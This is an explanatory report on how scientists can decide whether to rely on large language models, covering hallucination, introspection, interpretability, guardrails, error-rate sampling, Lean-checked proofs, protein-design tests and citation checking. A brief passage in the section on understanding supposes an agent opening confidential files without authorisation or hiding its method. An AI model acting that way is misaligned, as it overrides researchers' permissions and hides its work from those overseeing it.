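# Interpretability, explainability and guardrails as ways to trust large language models in scientific work

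## What introspection, interpretability, explainability and guardrails each examine

Large language models (LLMs) are neural networks trained first to predict text, using a very large collection of documents, and then to answer questions and carry out tasks. Scientists use them to find literature, extract data from papers, write code, analyse results and propose hypotheses and proofs. Much of their output is correct, but some is false, and the false parts tend to be as well written as the true ones, so researchers have to decide which outputs to rely on.

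You can often find out whether a model's output is correct by testing it directly, such as by looking up the number, running the code or repeating the measurement, but this takes time, and sometimes there is nothing to test against yet. Four other approaches can supplement direct testing. Introspection is a model's accurate report of its own internal state. Interpretability is the study of what the numbers inside the model represent and how they produce its output. Explainability covers methods that give a person reasons for a particular answer. Guardrails are rules, filters and checks around the model that block, change or flag its inputs and outputs.

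Suppose a chemist asks an LLM for the melting point of an amide that only a few papers mention, and asks it to cite a source. The LLM replies "187–189 °C" and lists authors, a title, a journal and a year.

### From the question to the answer

The software first splits the question into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Ehrenhofer, Wallmersperger and Cuniberti (2025) found in *What do Large Language Models know about materials?* that everyday names such as iron and silver have their own token even in small vocabularies. Rarer names are split into several tokens, as the name of an obscure amide almost certainly would be. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every list with a weighted mixture of the lists for the tokens before it, so the list for the question's last token comes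 to reflect both the compound and the property. The list that the model computes at one layer for one piece of text is called an activation.

The model uses the final activation to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the calculation again. With the "temperature" setting at zero, it always picks the most probable token; otherwise it picks at random, weighted by probability. This loop produces the digits of "187" and the authors' names in the reference without looking anything up. If the model is connected to a search engine or a database, the software adds the retrieved text to the prompt and runs the same loop. The loop also produces the chain of thought, which is reasoning that many models write out before the final answer. This reasoning can improve the answer because later tokens depend on earlier ones.

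Two stages of training set the model's parameters, or weights, which govern all these calculations. Pretraining adjusts the weights to predict text, which produces a base model that continues a passage but does not reliably answer a question. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and further training shifts the LLM towards answers that the second model scores highly.

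### Why the false answers arise

Ehrenhofer and colleagues asked small open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) for the melting temperatures of the elements. The models gave a number every time for helium, which doesn't freeze at normal pressure, and also gave numbers for elements too short-lived for anyone to have measured. Models with three billion parameters gave more correct values than those with one billion, but still gave nonsensical ones. These were base models, without post-training or search, so the result illustrates how such errors can arise but provides little evidence of how often current assistants make them.

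Such an output is a hallucination, which is fluent text that is false or that the sources given to the model do not support. The chemist's answer could be false because the amide does not melt at 187 °C, or unsupported because the system retrieved a real paper that gives a different figure.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, derive a lower limit on errors after pretraining. Their argument starts from the fact that a model which assigns probabilities to statements can double as a classifier: count a statement as valid if its probability exceeds a threshold, and as an error otherwise. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible false ones. Even if the training text contains no errors,

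error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

The misclassification rate is measured on a test set that is half valid statements and half false ones. The term δ measures how far the model's probabilities depart from calibration, and Kalai and colleagues argue that it is small after pretraining. For example, each person has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is tiny. A model that cannot tell right dates from wrong ones misclassifies nearly half of the test statements, and the formula then implies that nearly all the birthdays it generates are wrong. In a related result, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

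A molecule's structure constrains its melting point, so melting points are not quite as arbitrary as birthdays. *In-Context Molecular Property Prediction with LLMs* (Busch, Tacke and colleagues, 2026) tested what models can do with such properties. It asked nine models from the GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 families for known values, without worked examples, and counted how many answers matched to three significant digits.

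| Values requested | Exact matches | Correlation with the true values |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic weights | 95–100%, depending on the model | 1.00 |
| Boiling points listed on Wikipedia | 16–78%, depending on the model | 0.88 |
| Solubilities from a well-known benchmark | 0.33% | 0.78 |
| Antiviral potencies published after the models' training | 0.13% | 0.37 |

For the antiviral potencies, only the first digit carried information. The second and third digits were right about one time in ten, no better than chance. If the chemist's amide behaves like those compounds, "187–189 °C" may mean only "somewhere between 100 and 200 °C", yet it looks the same as a value the model has memorised. The reference is equally suspect. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most responses in its test cited at least one paper that no index lists.

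Hallucination persists even though post-training often aims to reduce it, and Kalai and colleagues attribute this to how models are tested. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right then scores p points on average, and abstaining scores zero, so guessing never does worse on average. (If a wrong answer lost a point, the guess would average 2p − 1 and would beat abstaining only if p were above one half.) Human feedback can also contribute, because the models that predict human preferences are imperfect stand-ins for truth, as *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) notes, and training against them can favour answers that merely sound plausible.

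*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) also reviews a proof that no LLM can be free of hallucination on every possible input. The proof doesn't show how often an LLM will get melting points wrong, so it matters less to the chemist than it may appear to. But the review cites evidence that larger models carry usable internal signals of their own uncertainty. Several of the checks on an LLM depend on reading those signals.

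### Where each approach acts

The chemist could simply type a follow-up: did you recall that figure or estimate it? The model runs the same loop and writes a reply, perhaps that it estimated the value from similar amides. Whether this is introspection depends on what caused the reply. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions:

- The report must be accurate.
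- It must depend causally on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report.
- The influence must run inside the model, and not through text the model has already written.
- The report must draw on an internal representation of the state itself, and not merely put an impulse into words.

A model that outputs "I am a transformer-based language model" meets the first condition but may fail the second, since it could have learned the sentence in training. The reply about similar amides may also be a sensible inference that anyone could draw from the conversation. Lindsey argues that conversation alone cannot distinguish introspection from such learned or inferred answers. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) sets a stricter standard, requiring a model to report its own state better than it reports the states of other models.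 From here on, this report uses a definition close to Lindsey's, in which introspection is an accurate report of an internal state that the state itself caused and that the model did not merely infer from the text.

Interpretability examines a model's internals without relying on its self-reports. A researcher who has the weights can run the chemist's question, save the activations at a chosen layer, and look for a pattern that differs between correct and invented values. One tool for this is a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict a property (here, whether the answer is correct) from activations. The researcher can also alter an activation and see whether the melting point in the model's answer changes.

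Explainability produces an explanation that a person can read. It might be a written justification, or a display of the words in the prompt whose removal changes the answer most. Suppose the model predicts a melting point of 187 °C for an amide and adds that amides of this size usually melt between 150 and 200 °C. That statement could be correct even if it played no part in producing the prediction. An explanation's faithfulness is the degree to which it identifies what caused the output, and an explanation can be persuasive without being faithful.

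*Challenges in Guardrailing Large Language Models for Science* (Pantha, Ramasubramanian and colleagues, 2024) describes guardrails as mechanisms that monitor and control interactions with a model. The paper also includes constraints built into the model itself, but here the term covers only mechanisms that leave the model's computation alone. For the melting point, an input check could require an unambiguous identifier for the compound, and an output check could search for the cited paper and withhold the answer if no such paper exists. Pantha and colleagues argue that general-purpose guardrails are poorly suited to science because they may be unable to detect that a finding is out of date, that published results conflict, or that an attribution is wrong.

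Authors use "interpretability" and "explainability" inconsistently. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, finds three positions in the literature: that explaining a model requires interpretability first, that explainable models are interpretable but not always the reverse, and that the words are synonyms. Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen practitioners and researchers for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* and also found no consensus on definitions. *AI RMF 1.0*, the risk framework from the US standards institute NIST, nearly reverses the usage adopted here, tying explainability to a system's mechanisms and interpretability to the meaning of its output. The definitions at the start of this section are closer to those in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), where interpretability concerns how LLMs work in general and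 explainability concerns why a model gave a specific output. A reviewer who meets either word in a methods section should check whether the researchers examined activations or produced reasons, rather than rely on the label.

### Trust in people and reliance on models

Bruynseels, Asveld and van den Hoven (2025), in *Foundation models for research*, reserve the word "trust" for people and organisations and speak of "reliance" on LLMs, because trust involves more than expecting good results. On Annette Baier's account, the person you trust takes your interests into account out of goodwill. On Katherine Hawley's, that person has made a commitment and lives up to it, as a pilot does who accepts the job of flying you safely. An LLM has no goodwill and makes no commitments, so it can disappoint a chemist but cannot betray anyone. They make this distinction partly so that a human remains responsible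 for a wrong value.

Relying on an LLM differs from relying on a thermometer, whose physics is well understood, or on a database. Researchers can trace a result from a curated protein database to individual records, and from there to the original experiments, but they often can't do this for an answer from an LLM trained on the same records. An LLM's reliability also varies with the question, so success on one task does not guarantee success on another.

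A good record may be enough to justify trusting a system that answers one kind of question, such as AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Beisbart (2026) suggests in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence* that AlphaFold 2's successes make it seem fair to believe its next prediction, at least as an excellent approximation. But the chemist's LLM answered two kinds of question in a single reply, and a good record on melting points would be little evidence that its references were correct.

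A scientist, then, needs a narrow sort of reliance on the model, with grounds for expecting that this system is accurate enough for the purpose when given this kind of question about this kind of compound. Whether that also requires some understanding of how the model works is a separate dispute. Bruynseels and colleagues would add an expectation that the system follows procedures the field accepts, which they call "thick" reliance. The scientist can still place trust in the company that describes how it trained the model and in the colleague who reports having checked the value.

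### Scoring an error detector

Many of the checks give each answer a score, with higher scores for answers more likely to be wrong. AUROC is the usual measure of how well these scores work. It is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. For example, suppose two wrong answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and three correct answers score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair a wrong answer with a correct one, and the wrong answer scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

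To act on the scores, a laboratory has to choose a cut-off. Flagging everything above 0.5 catches one of the two errors but also flags one of the three correct answers. The share of correct answers that a detector flags is its false-positive rate, here 33%. Raising the cut-off to 0.8 lowers this rate to zero but leaves the AUROC unchanged, so a laboratory cannot tell from the AUROC alone how a detector will perform at the cut-off it uses.

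The false-positive rate is the share of correct values that a detector flags, not the share of its flags that are false. Suppose a group extracts 1,000 melting points, 50 of them wrong, and its detector catches 80% of the errors with a false-positive rate of 10%. It flags 40 wrong values and 95 correct ones, so about 70% of its flags are false.

### What access each approach needs

The checks a scientist can run depend largely on their access to the model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish black-box access (sending queries and reading outputs), grey-box access (seeing limited internal information, such as token probabilities) and white-box access (seeing all the internals, including activations, and being able to retrain the model). Four practical situations matter more for everyday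 research.

| Access | What the scientist can do | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Chat window | Read the answer and any visible reasoning; ask follow-up questions | Checking citations; reading explanations; asking the model about itself |
| Repeated sampling | Send the same or altered questions many times; sometimes read token probabilities | Measuring confidence; testing whether an explanation fits the model's behaviour |
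| Model weights | Record and change activations | Interpretability; controlled tests of introspection |
| Control of the deployment | Decide what reaches the model, what leaves it and which tools it can use | Guardrails |

Token probabilities are less widely available than the second row may suggest. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) obtained them from two closed models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, but the other closed services it tried either rejected the request or returned nothing usable.

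The kind of access in the last row does not require the kind in the row above it. A laboratory that calls a commercial model from its own script can filter every question and answer without seeing any activations, and one that runs an open-weight model on its own machines has all four kinds of access. Introspection can involve more than one kind. Anyone with a chat window can ask the chemist's follow-up question, but finding out whether the model's internal state caused the reply usually requires the weights.

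## Deciding what evidence a scientific use needs

How much checking an output needs depends on what the scientist will do with it. If a chemist wants a melting point only to choose a heating bath, a wrong value wastes an afternoon. If the value is going into a database that other groups will rely on, an error could spread for years before anyone notices. The scientist can ask whether someone can check the output without trusting the model, how much harm an undetected error would do, and whether anyone needs to understand how the model arrived at the result. The answers differ a lot between a proof, a protein design and a literature review.

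| Output | Check that does not rely on the model | Cost of an undetected error | Need to understand the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-checked proof | Complete, once experts agree that the formal statement is the right one | High, because later results build on it | High for mathematicians, low for someone who only applies the theorem |
| Protein meant to bind a target | Direct, at the price of a laboratory test | Low in a first screen, high in a patient | Low for binding, higher for side effects |
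| Literature synthesis | Partial: experts can check claims but can hardly check omissions | Depends on the decision it informs | High, because its author has to defend it |

### A proof that a computer can check

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The solution shows that smooth three-dimensional flow can break down by developing a singularity in finite time. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that 10,000 AI agents found the proof, running on a model that the public cannot use. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) came with a written proof and a second version in Lean, a language that makes each step explicit enough for a computer to check.

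Lean has a small core program that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier results by fixed rules. This check doesn't depend on who or what wrote the steps, so nobody has to trust the agents, even if they hallucinated in thousands of failed attempts before one passed.

People still have to check the statement. Suppose someone formalises "no smooth solution exists for all time" but defines "smooth solution" so strictly that nothing could qualify. Lean would accept a proof of that statement, but the result would have no bearing on fluids. A reviewer should therefore run the check again, list the axioms the proof uses (which also exposes any gap left under a placeholder), and compare the definitions and final statement with the original problem. This takes expertise, but far less work than reading the whole proof.

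Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, argues that a Lean check may offer no confidence in the accompanying written proof, because an AI system translates between the two and can change the meaning. Hansen proves that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve. This result covers all possible texts, so it doesn't show how often actual translations go wrong. Hansen's more practical claim is that OpenAI's Lean proof does not match its written one. If so, the theorem that Lean checked still holds, but no computer has verified the argument that mathematicians read in the paper.

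Formally checking a proof used to take too much work for most research. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, starts from a 2005 estimate that formalising one page of an undergraduate textbook takes 40 working hours. Cook assumes that a research page takes 20 times as long, so OpenAI's 166 pages would have needed 132,800 hours of human work. OpenAI took 17 hours. Cook compares labour with elapsed time, and the factor of 20 is a guess, but the saving would be huge even if that guess were far off. A scientist who uses an LLM for mathematics can now reasonably ask for a formal proof as well as a written one.

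### A design that a laboratory can test

Laboratory tests can also replace trust in the model, though they cost more than a proof check and establish less. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, from November 2026, reported evidence that small proteins from the company's models bound to five targets. According to oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), a Japanese news report, OpenAI's partner Onava made and tested 322 designs, of which 35 (10.9%) bound. *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 凤凰网, explains that GPT-6.2 designed the shapes, but specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and picked the candidates for testing. The 10.9% is therefore the success rate of the whole pipeline, after filtering.

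An 11% success rate can be very useful in protein design, because nobody has to rely on a design before testing it. The same rate would make a source of melting points useless. If each design binds with probability p, and the results are independent, the chance that all n designs fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.109 this drops below 5% at n = 26, so a laboratory that tests 26 designs has about a 95% chance of finding at least one that binds.

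That calculation assumes an average target, but success varied widely between targets. IL-17A accounted for 18 of the 35 successes, VEGF-A for eight, PD-L1 for five, IL-7Rα for three and TrkA for one. If Onava tested about 64 designs per target, a laboratory would need about ten designs for a target like IL-17A and about 190 for one like TrkA. Success also depends on the task. When the models redesigned the binding loops of six nanobodies (small antibody fragments), 128 of 182 new sequences (70%) bound. I would be wary of 凤凰网's comparison with RFdiffusion, a specialised design program whose original paper reported 19%, because the totals are hard to compare unless the targets match.

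A binding test also measures only binding. As oaoage notes, tests of specificity, stability, biological activity and safety come later. The consequences of an error grow more serious at each stage, and a good result at one stage does not replace testing at the next.

### A literature synthesis that nobody can check in full

Suppose the chemist now asks an LLM to summarise what 400 papers report about how a family of amides breaks down in water. A colleague can check any one sentence against the paper it cites. But to be sure the summary has left out nothing important, the colleague would have to repeat the search and read the papers, which is the work the chemist hoped to avoid.

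Some scientists who use these tools worry about omissions as well as false statements. The US research institute Ai2 interviewed 17 natural, applied and social scientists for *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*. Several said they compare AI answers with the original publications, and some worried about tools that retrieve only the studies that support a favoured hypothesis. Ai2 proposes testing whether a literature-review system overlooks contradictory evidence.

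A laboratory can run a small version of that test itself. Before anyone sees the synthesis, a colleague lists 20 papers that a good review should cover, including some that disagree with the majority. If the synthesis covers 18 of them, its estimated coverage is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 70% to 97%. This estimate is probably too high, because colleagues tend to remember papers that are well known and easy to find. Checking the accuracy of the claims requires a separate sample, since a synthesis can cover every important paper and still misreport half of them.

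### Measuring reliability on your own task

When nobody can check every output, the best available evidence is an error rate from a sample of the same work. Researchers should draw the cases at random from those they intend to give the model, and fix the model version, the prompt and the number of cases in advance. Experts should grade the answers without knowing which came from the model, which is possible if they also grade some answers from human researchers. It helps to give part of the sample to two graders, because if they often disagree about what counts as an error, the error rate won't be very informative.

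The evidence should include an interval as well as the error rate. If the experts find 12 errors in 200 answers, the estimate is 6%, and a standard method (Wilson's) gives a 95% interval of about 3.5% to 10%. A group that can tolerate an error rate of at most 5% cannot yet tell whether the model is good enough.

If the experts find no errors at all, a shortcut called the rule of three gives an upper bound. The chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is now the true error rate. The largest p that is still compatible with a clean sample, at the usual 95% level, makes this chance equal to 5%:

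(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. Thirty clean cases therefore support only the claim that the error rate is below 10%, while 300 support the claim that it is below 1%. If the true rate were 1% or higher, 300 clean cases in a row would occur less than 5% of the time. One error in 300 raises the upper bound to about 1.6%, and a group that planned to allow for one error would need 473 cases to support a rate below 1%.

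The cases have to be independent, and in data extraction they often aren't. Suppose the 300 melting points come from ten papers, and a confusing table layout makes the model misread every value in a paper. The group has then effectively tested only ten cases, and ten cases without an error support only the claim that the error rate is below 26% (calculated with the exact formula, since 3/n is less accurate for samples this small). It would do better to take one value from each of 300 papers. Graders can also miss errors. If they catch only 80% of them, an upper bound of 1% on the rate of errors they find means an upper bound of 1.25% on the true error rate.

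A model update invalidates the measured error rate. Providers sometimes change the model behind a product name, and a new prompt or search tool can also change the answers, so the laboratory should record the version and date alongside the error rate. After an update, it can rerun its old cases to check quickly whether the answers have become worse, but it needs fresh cases to establish a new bound on the error rate, particularly if it used the old ones to improve the prompt.

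The result also doesn't carry over to different kinds of cases. Tests by Busch and colleagues illustrate this with the gap between atomic weights and antiviral potencies. If the chemist samples simple amides and then asks about amides with metal atoms attached, the bound no longer applies. An automated validator may catch an impossible value in the new cases, but it won't provide a new error rate.

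### What published benchmarks add

A laboratory that uses published benchmark results does not have to grade answers itself, but it has to accept other people's questions and definition of an error. *SciTrust 2.0* (Herron, Yin and Wang, 2025) compared seven models on truthfulness, resistance to deliberately altered questions, safety and research ethics. For the open-ended science questions, GPT-4o wrote about 500 question-and-answer pairs in each of four fields, based on review articles, and then revised them twice. Ten scientists rated small samples and preferred the revised versions. GPT-4o also produced one of the main sets of scores for the models' answers, so a misconception of its own could have gone uncorrected in the questions, the reference answers and those scores.

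The benchmark also used two automatic hallucination detectors. SelfCheck NLI samples several answers to the same question and measures how much they contradict the original answer. Lynx-8B is a model that compares the answer with a reference. For the chemistry questions they gave these hallucination rates:

| Model | SelfCheck NLI | Lynx-8B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-o4-mini | 7% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 23% | 91% |
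| Llama 4 Scout | 45% | 61% |

The detectors disagree about how often each model hallucinates and whether Claude or Llama is more reliable, perhaps partly because they measure different things. A model that repeats the same wrong answer will pass SelfCheck, while Lynx may penalise a correct answer for going beyond the reference. These models are now old, so their scores are of little use for choosing a model today. The disagreement still matters, because reviewers can learn very little from a low benchmark "hallucination rate" cited in a paper unless they know which detector was used.

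Herron and colleagues also found that general-purpose models mostly beat models built for science, so a "scientific" label is no evidence of reliability. Specialised training may not be the cause, because some of the science models were much smaller or older. A benchmark can help a laboratory decide which two or three models to test on its own cases.

### What scientists expect of simulations

Scientists already have a standard for relying on computer models that they can't check case by case. Highfield (2026) describes its parts in *How Science Works*. Verification checks whether the program solves its equations correctly. Validation checks whether those equations represent the real system well enough for the purpose. Uncertainty quantification estimates how much the prediction could vary because the inputs aren't known exactly.

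Peter Coveney's team applied this standard to CovidSim, the Imperial College model that helped shape Britain's response to COVID-19 in 2020. They selected 60 of its 940 parameters and ran the model thousands of times with different plausible values for them. Nineteen parameters dominated the predictions. Three of them (the latent period, the effectiveness of social distancing and the delay before suspected cases isolate) accounted for between half and two-thirds of the variation in predicted deaths. In one scenario, the average predicted death toll was almost double the figure from the single run in Imperial's report.

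For an LLM, verification establishes little, because the software can do all its arithmetic correctly and still output a false melting point. The blind-graded sample serves as validation. Uncertainty quantification is harder to apply to an LLM. An epidemiologist can give a plausible range for a disease's latent period, but nobody can do so for a neural network's weights, because they have no physical meaning.

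Edeling and Coveney (2026), in *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces*, get around this by using the training data. They look for a few directions in the space of weights along which the network's average error curves most sharply, which are the directions that the data constrain best. Each direction j gets a variance,

σⱼ² = 1 / (βλⱼ + 1/σ₀²)

where λⱼ is the curvature, σ₀² is the variance before the data have any influence, and β sets how much the data count. They then draw many slightly different sets of weights, run the network with each one and treat the spread of its outputs as the uncertainty. They keep adding directions until the 90% intervals contain at least 90% of a set of values held out from training.

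The choice of β mattered a great deal. In standard Bayesian statistics, β grows with the number of training examples, which shrinks the variances and can make the intervals far too narrow. Edeling and Coveney drop that growth. For a network with about a million weights that predicts the strength of concrete, their version reached 90% coverage with three directions, while the standard version reached only about 60% with fifty. They chose the number of directions using the same hundred or so held-out values on which they measured coverage, so I'd want to see the coverage on fresh data before relying on it.

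Edeling and Coveney also tried the method on a small language model that writes molecules as strings of characters. With three directions, the share of valid molecules fell from 87% to 44%. This test measured how sensitive the model is to changes in its weights, but did not identify which outputs were wrong. Edeling and Coveney leave fine-tuned LLMs to future work, and Highfield, who has written with Coveney, says that nobody has yet shown that the method detects a chatbot's hallucinations. The method also requires the model's weights and suitable training data, which a scientist using a commercial model doesn't have.

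### Whether a good record justifies belief

Philosophers disagree about whether passing tests like these is enough when nobody can follow the computation. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, hold that it can be. Their view, computational reliabilism, is that a scientist may believe a simulation's result if a reliable process produced it. Evidence of reliability can come from verification and validation, checks that results survive changes in the assumptions, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. Durán later extended the account to algorithms more broadly, as an alternative to justifying results by exposing an algorithm's internal workings. *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021) makes the same case for medical AI.

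The opposing worry goes back to Paul Humphreys. In a 2009 passage quoted by Durán, he wrote that "no human can examine and justify every element" of the computation behind a simulation. Mathematicians can often survey a proof and see why its conclusion follows, but they can't do this with a simulation. Humphreys called this epistemic opacity. But in an earlier book, quoted in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology*, he argued that computational science has to give up insisting on transparency, and that working out a replacement would take a book of its own.

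Kathleen Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020) distinguishes between knowing the algorithm, knowing the code that implements it and knowing what happened in a particular run. A system can have a good track record even if its users know none of these, and they may not be able to tell from that record whether a particular result is an artefact of the input. Koskinen's *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* raises a social version of the problem. Accounts of how scientists depend on one another assume colleagues who can answer for their contributions, and an opaque AI system doesn't fit that role.

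Eamon Duede's *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2023) avoids much of this dispute by distinguishing discovery from justification. If mathematicians use a neural network to find a pattern and then prove that it holds, the network's opacity does not weaken the theorem, because the proof justifies it. Opacity becomes a problem when the network's output itself has to serve as the evidence.

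This fits the Navier–Stokes result well, since the agents made the discovery and Lean supplies the justification. Humphreys's worry still applies, because nobody inspects every step that Lean takes either. But Lean's core is small, applies fixed rules and does the same job each time, which makes it about the best case for relying on a track record. The proteins fit too, because the binding test provides the evidence and would do so equally well if a random number generator had produced the designs.

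The disagreement matters for the literature synthesis. If the chemist relies on the summary as it stands, the model's output is the evidence. A reliabilist would ask for the model's record on similar syntheses, which few laboratories have. A critic could reply that even a good record doesn't show whether this summary missed the one contradictory paper. I think the critic is right, but the same is true of a human assistant's summary. The practical answer is to change how the chemist uses the synthesis. If the chemist treats it as a list of leads and reads the papers behind the claims that matter, most of the justification comes from the papers again. The risk of omissions remains, and the test with a colleague's list can only estimate it.

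*Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* argues that people who act on a system's results have a duty to assess them rather than simply assume they are correct, because an error could have serious moral and legal consequences. A provider's statement that its model is reliable doesn't fulfill that duty.

### When the aim is to understand

A scientist may need more than a true result. On September 11, 2026, three days after OpenAI's announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration about this. Tao (2026), one of the signatories, posted it in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The medallists accept that LLMs can now solve major open problems, but they complain that solving problems was only ever a proxy for "conceptual understanding and insight". A solution to a famous problem used to be a reliable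 sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying until students could learn them. When AI companies produce solutions quickly and as a benchmark, this discussion and simplification may not follow.

In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but argues that what counts as understanding changes. The classification of finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb, and communities can work through AI proofs together in the same way. They may well do so, but it would take time and willing people, which is the medallists' point, and a Lean check provides neither.

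The evidence someone needs before relying on an output depends on what they want to do with it. An engineer who only needs to know whether a theorem is true can rely on a Lean check of its proof. A mathematician who wants to apply the proof's ideas to another problem has to understand the argument, and no measure of reliability can provide that understanding.

The scientists in the Ai2 interviews made similar distinctions in other fields. Ai2 sorted their concerns into five dimensions of trust: validation, privacy, objectivity, accountability and transparency. Only validation is mainly about whether the answer is right. An agent could analyse a dataset perfectly and still make the result unusable by opening confidential files without the researcher's authorisation, or by hiding the method it used. One early-career biologist limited their use of AI while learning skills they hoped to teach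 to students, a reason that would apply even if the model never made a mistake. Ai2 interviewed 17 people from a network it had built through earlier surveys, so the interviews can show what some scientists care about but not how common each concern is.

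## Checking citations and tracing claims to sources

Anyone with a chat window and access to a library can check an LLM's answer against its sources. Suppose the LLM tells the chemist that an amide "melts at 187–189 °C and breaks down in water above pH 9", and cites a paper for both. The check has five steps:

1. Split the answer into claims that each assert one thing and make sense alone. The sentence above contains two.
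2. Confirm that the cited work exists. Follow the DOI (the permanent identifier that publishers assign), search for the title separately, and compare the authors, journal and year with the record.
3. Find the passage in the full text that bears on the claim.
4. Decide whether it supports the claim fully, partly or not at all. A melting point for the amide's hydrochloride salt is no support for a claim about the amide. If the passage only quotes another paper, go to that one.
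5. Search for work that disagrees, including later papers that cite the source and any correction or retraction.

The second step can wrongly suggest that a work exists or that it doesn't. Google Scholar creates entries marked "[CITATION]" for works it knows only from other papers' reference lists, so such an entry doesn't prove that the work exists. In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, the university librarian Aaron Tay traced one non-existent reference to papers apparently published in 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT. A lookup can also fail when the work does exist. In *OpenBioRQ*, Jeong (2026) first counted invented references with a program that treated temporary server refusals as missing records, which overstated the number more than tenfold.

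### Four ways a citation can fail

An invented reference describes a work that nobody wrote. Nature (2026) reports that the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac found a citation whose title resembled that of a preprint he posted in 2021. The citation listed the journal as *Nature*, but he had never published the preprint there, and the DOI didn't lead to the journal.

Other references point to a real work but get its details wrong. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of research on computing education, found a reference with a real title and the correct venue that listed prominent people in the field as authors, none of whom had written the paper. The audit counted this as a hallucinated reference, but a stricter definition would also require the title to be false. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) notes that studies define hallucination differently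 and check different numbers of fields in each reference, so their rates are hard to compare.

A citation can also be accurate in every detail without supporting the claim. One model Jeong tested wrote that "vaccine efficacy remained ~91% against symptomatic COVID-19" and gave a PubMed number. The number belongs to a real eye study that never mentions a vaccine. The efficacy figure was roughly right, and the model had named the correct trial in its text, so the remedy here is to find the trial's own paper rather than delete the claim.

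Selective citation is the hardest failure to detect. Suppose five papers report the amide's melting point. Four give 187–189 °C, and the fifth, which used a more carefully purified sample, gives 194 °C. Impurities usually lower a melting point. If the LLM cites only the first four papers, every citation passes the first four steps of the check, but the chemist still gets the wrong value.

### Error rates without a search tool

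Models invent references most often when they have to recall them from training. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) asked ten models for references in four fields and looked up all 69,557 in three scholarly databases. The share without a good match ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. These figures somewhat overstate how often models invent references, because a web search found that 8 of 75 sampled unmatched references were real.

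All ten models did worse when Naser asked for "recent and influential" work than for "seminal and foundational" work, probably because recent papers appear less often in their training text. When at least three models named the same work, it existed 95.6% of the time. Checking for this agreement is a useful filter for well-known papers, but obscure ones will rarely pass it.

Requiring more citations may not help. Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, generated 36 academic documents with Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.1 and two other systems. Stricter citation requirements were associated with more invalid references, while looser prompts produced more unsupported claims. The sample is small, but the trade-off is plausible because a model that must cite a reference for every sentence will sometimes have no valid one to cite.

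Papers that models leave out are harder to count than papers they invent, but there are signs that models favor well-known work. The real papers named by the models in Naser's study had a median of between 359 and 1,133 citations, depending on the model. Such a preference would leave out work like the chemist's fifth paper, a careful measurement in a little-read journal.

### What retrieval changes

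Retrieval means searching a collection of documents and placing the best-matching passages in the prompt before the model answers. The model can then copy a reference from the prompt instead of reconstructing it from training. But it can still copy the reference inaccurately or attach it to the wrong sentence.

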